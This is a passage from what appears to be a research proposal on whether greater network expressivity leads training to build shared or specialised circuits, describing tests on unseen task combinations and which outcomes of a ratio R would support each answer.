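Tests on unseen combinations are separate from these measures of sharing. Each test task keeps the private modules of a training task but replaces its pool modules with a different set from the pool. The whole combination is therefore new at full overlap. Tasks at zero overlap have no pool modules to replace, so those networks serve as a control in which the deletion tests should find no shared modules.

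Before training the three largest widths, the researchers would fit their model to the four smallest and publish its predictions for $R$, the amount of sharing and the accuracy on unseen combinations.

### Which results would support which answer

Expressivity would favour general circuits if $R$ rose with both storage and computation under all three data rules at overlaps between 0.25 and 0.75. As the ordinary networks grow, they should also share more circuitry and do better on unseen combinations. Better accuracy alone would be weaker evidence, since larger networks might just make fewer errors with the same mixture of circuits.

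The opposite answer would require $R$ to decrease over the same range of conditions. Larger ordinary networks would also share less computation between tasks, even as they got better at the tasks in their training data. Training could still favour specialised circuits at an overlap of 0.75 if they were easier to build separately, but $R$ would then have to be compared with the circuits that training produced.

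If the slope reliably changed sign depending on the overlap, the data rule or the type of expressivity, the question would have no single answer. For example, $R$ might fall as networks gained storage and rise as they gained computation. A successful model would then have to predict where the sign changes. More than one crossover point along the same range of widths would also rule out a simple answer.

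$R$ could also rise while ordinary networks share less. Efficiency would then poorly predict which circuits training builds, and researchers would have to explain the difference through learning speed or interference. If $R$ stayed flat while sharing changed, the effect of expressivity would likewise come from training, not efficiency.

None of these results would transfer directly to language models, because nobody knows how much the tasks that language models learn overlap. Researchers could begin to test whether the results transfer by adding task families with a known overlap to ordinary training text, as Huang and colleagues did with comparison and addition tasks, and checking whether the quantitative model from the small networks still predicts what happens.
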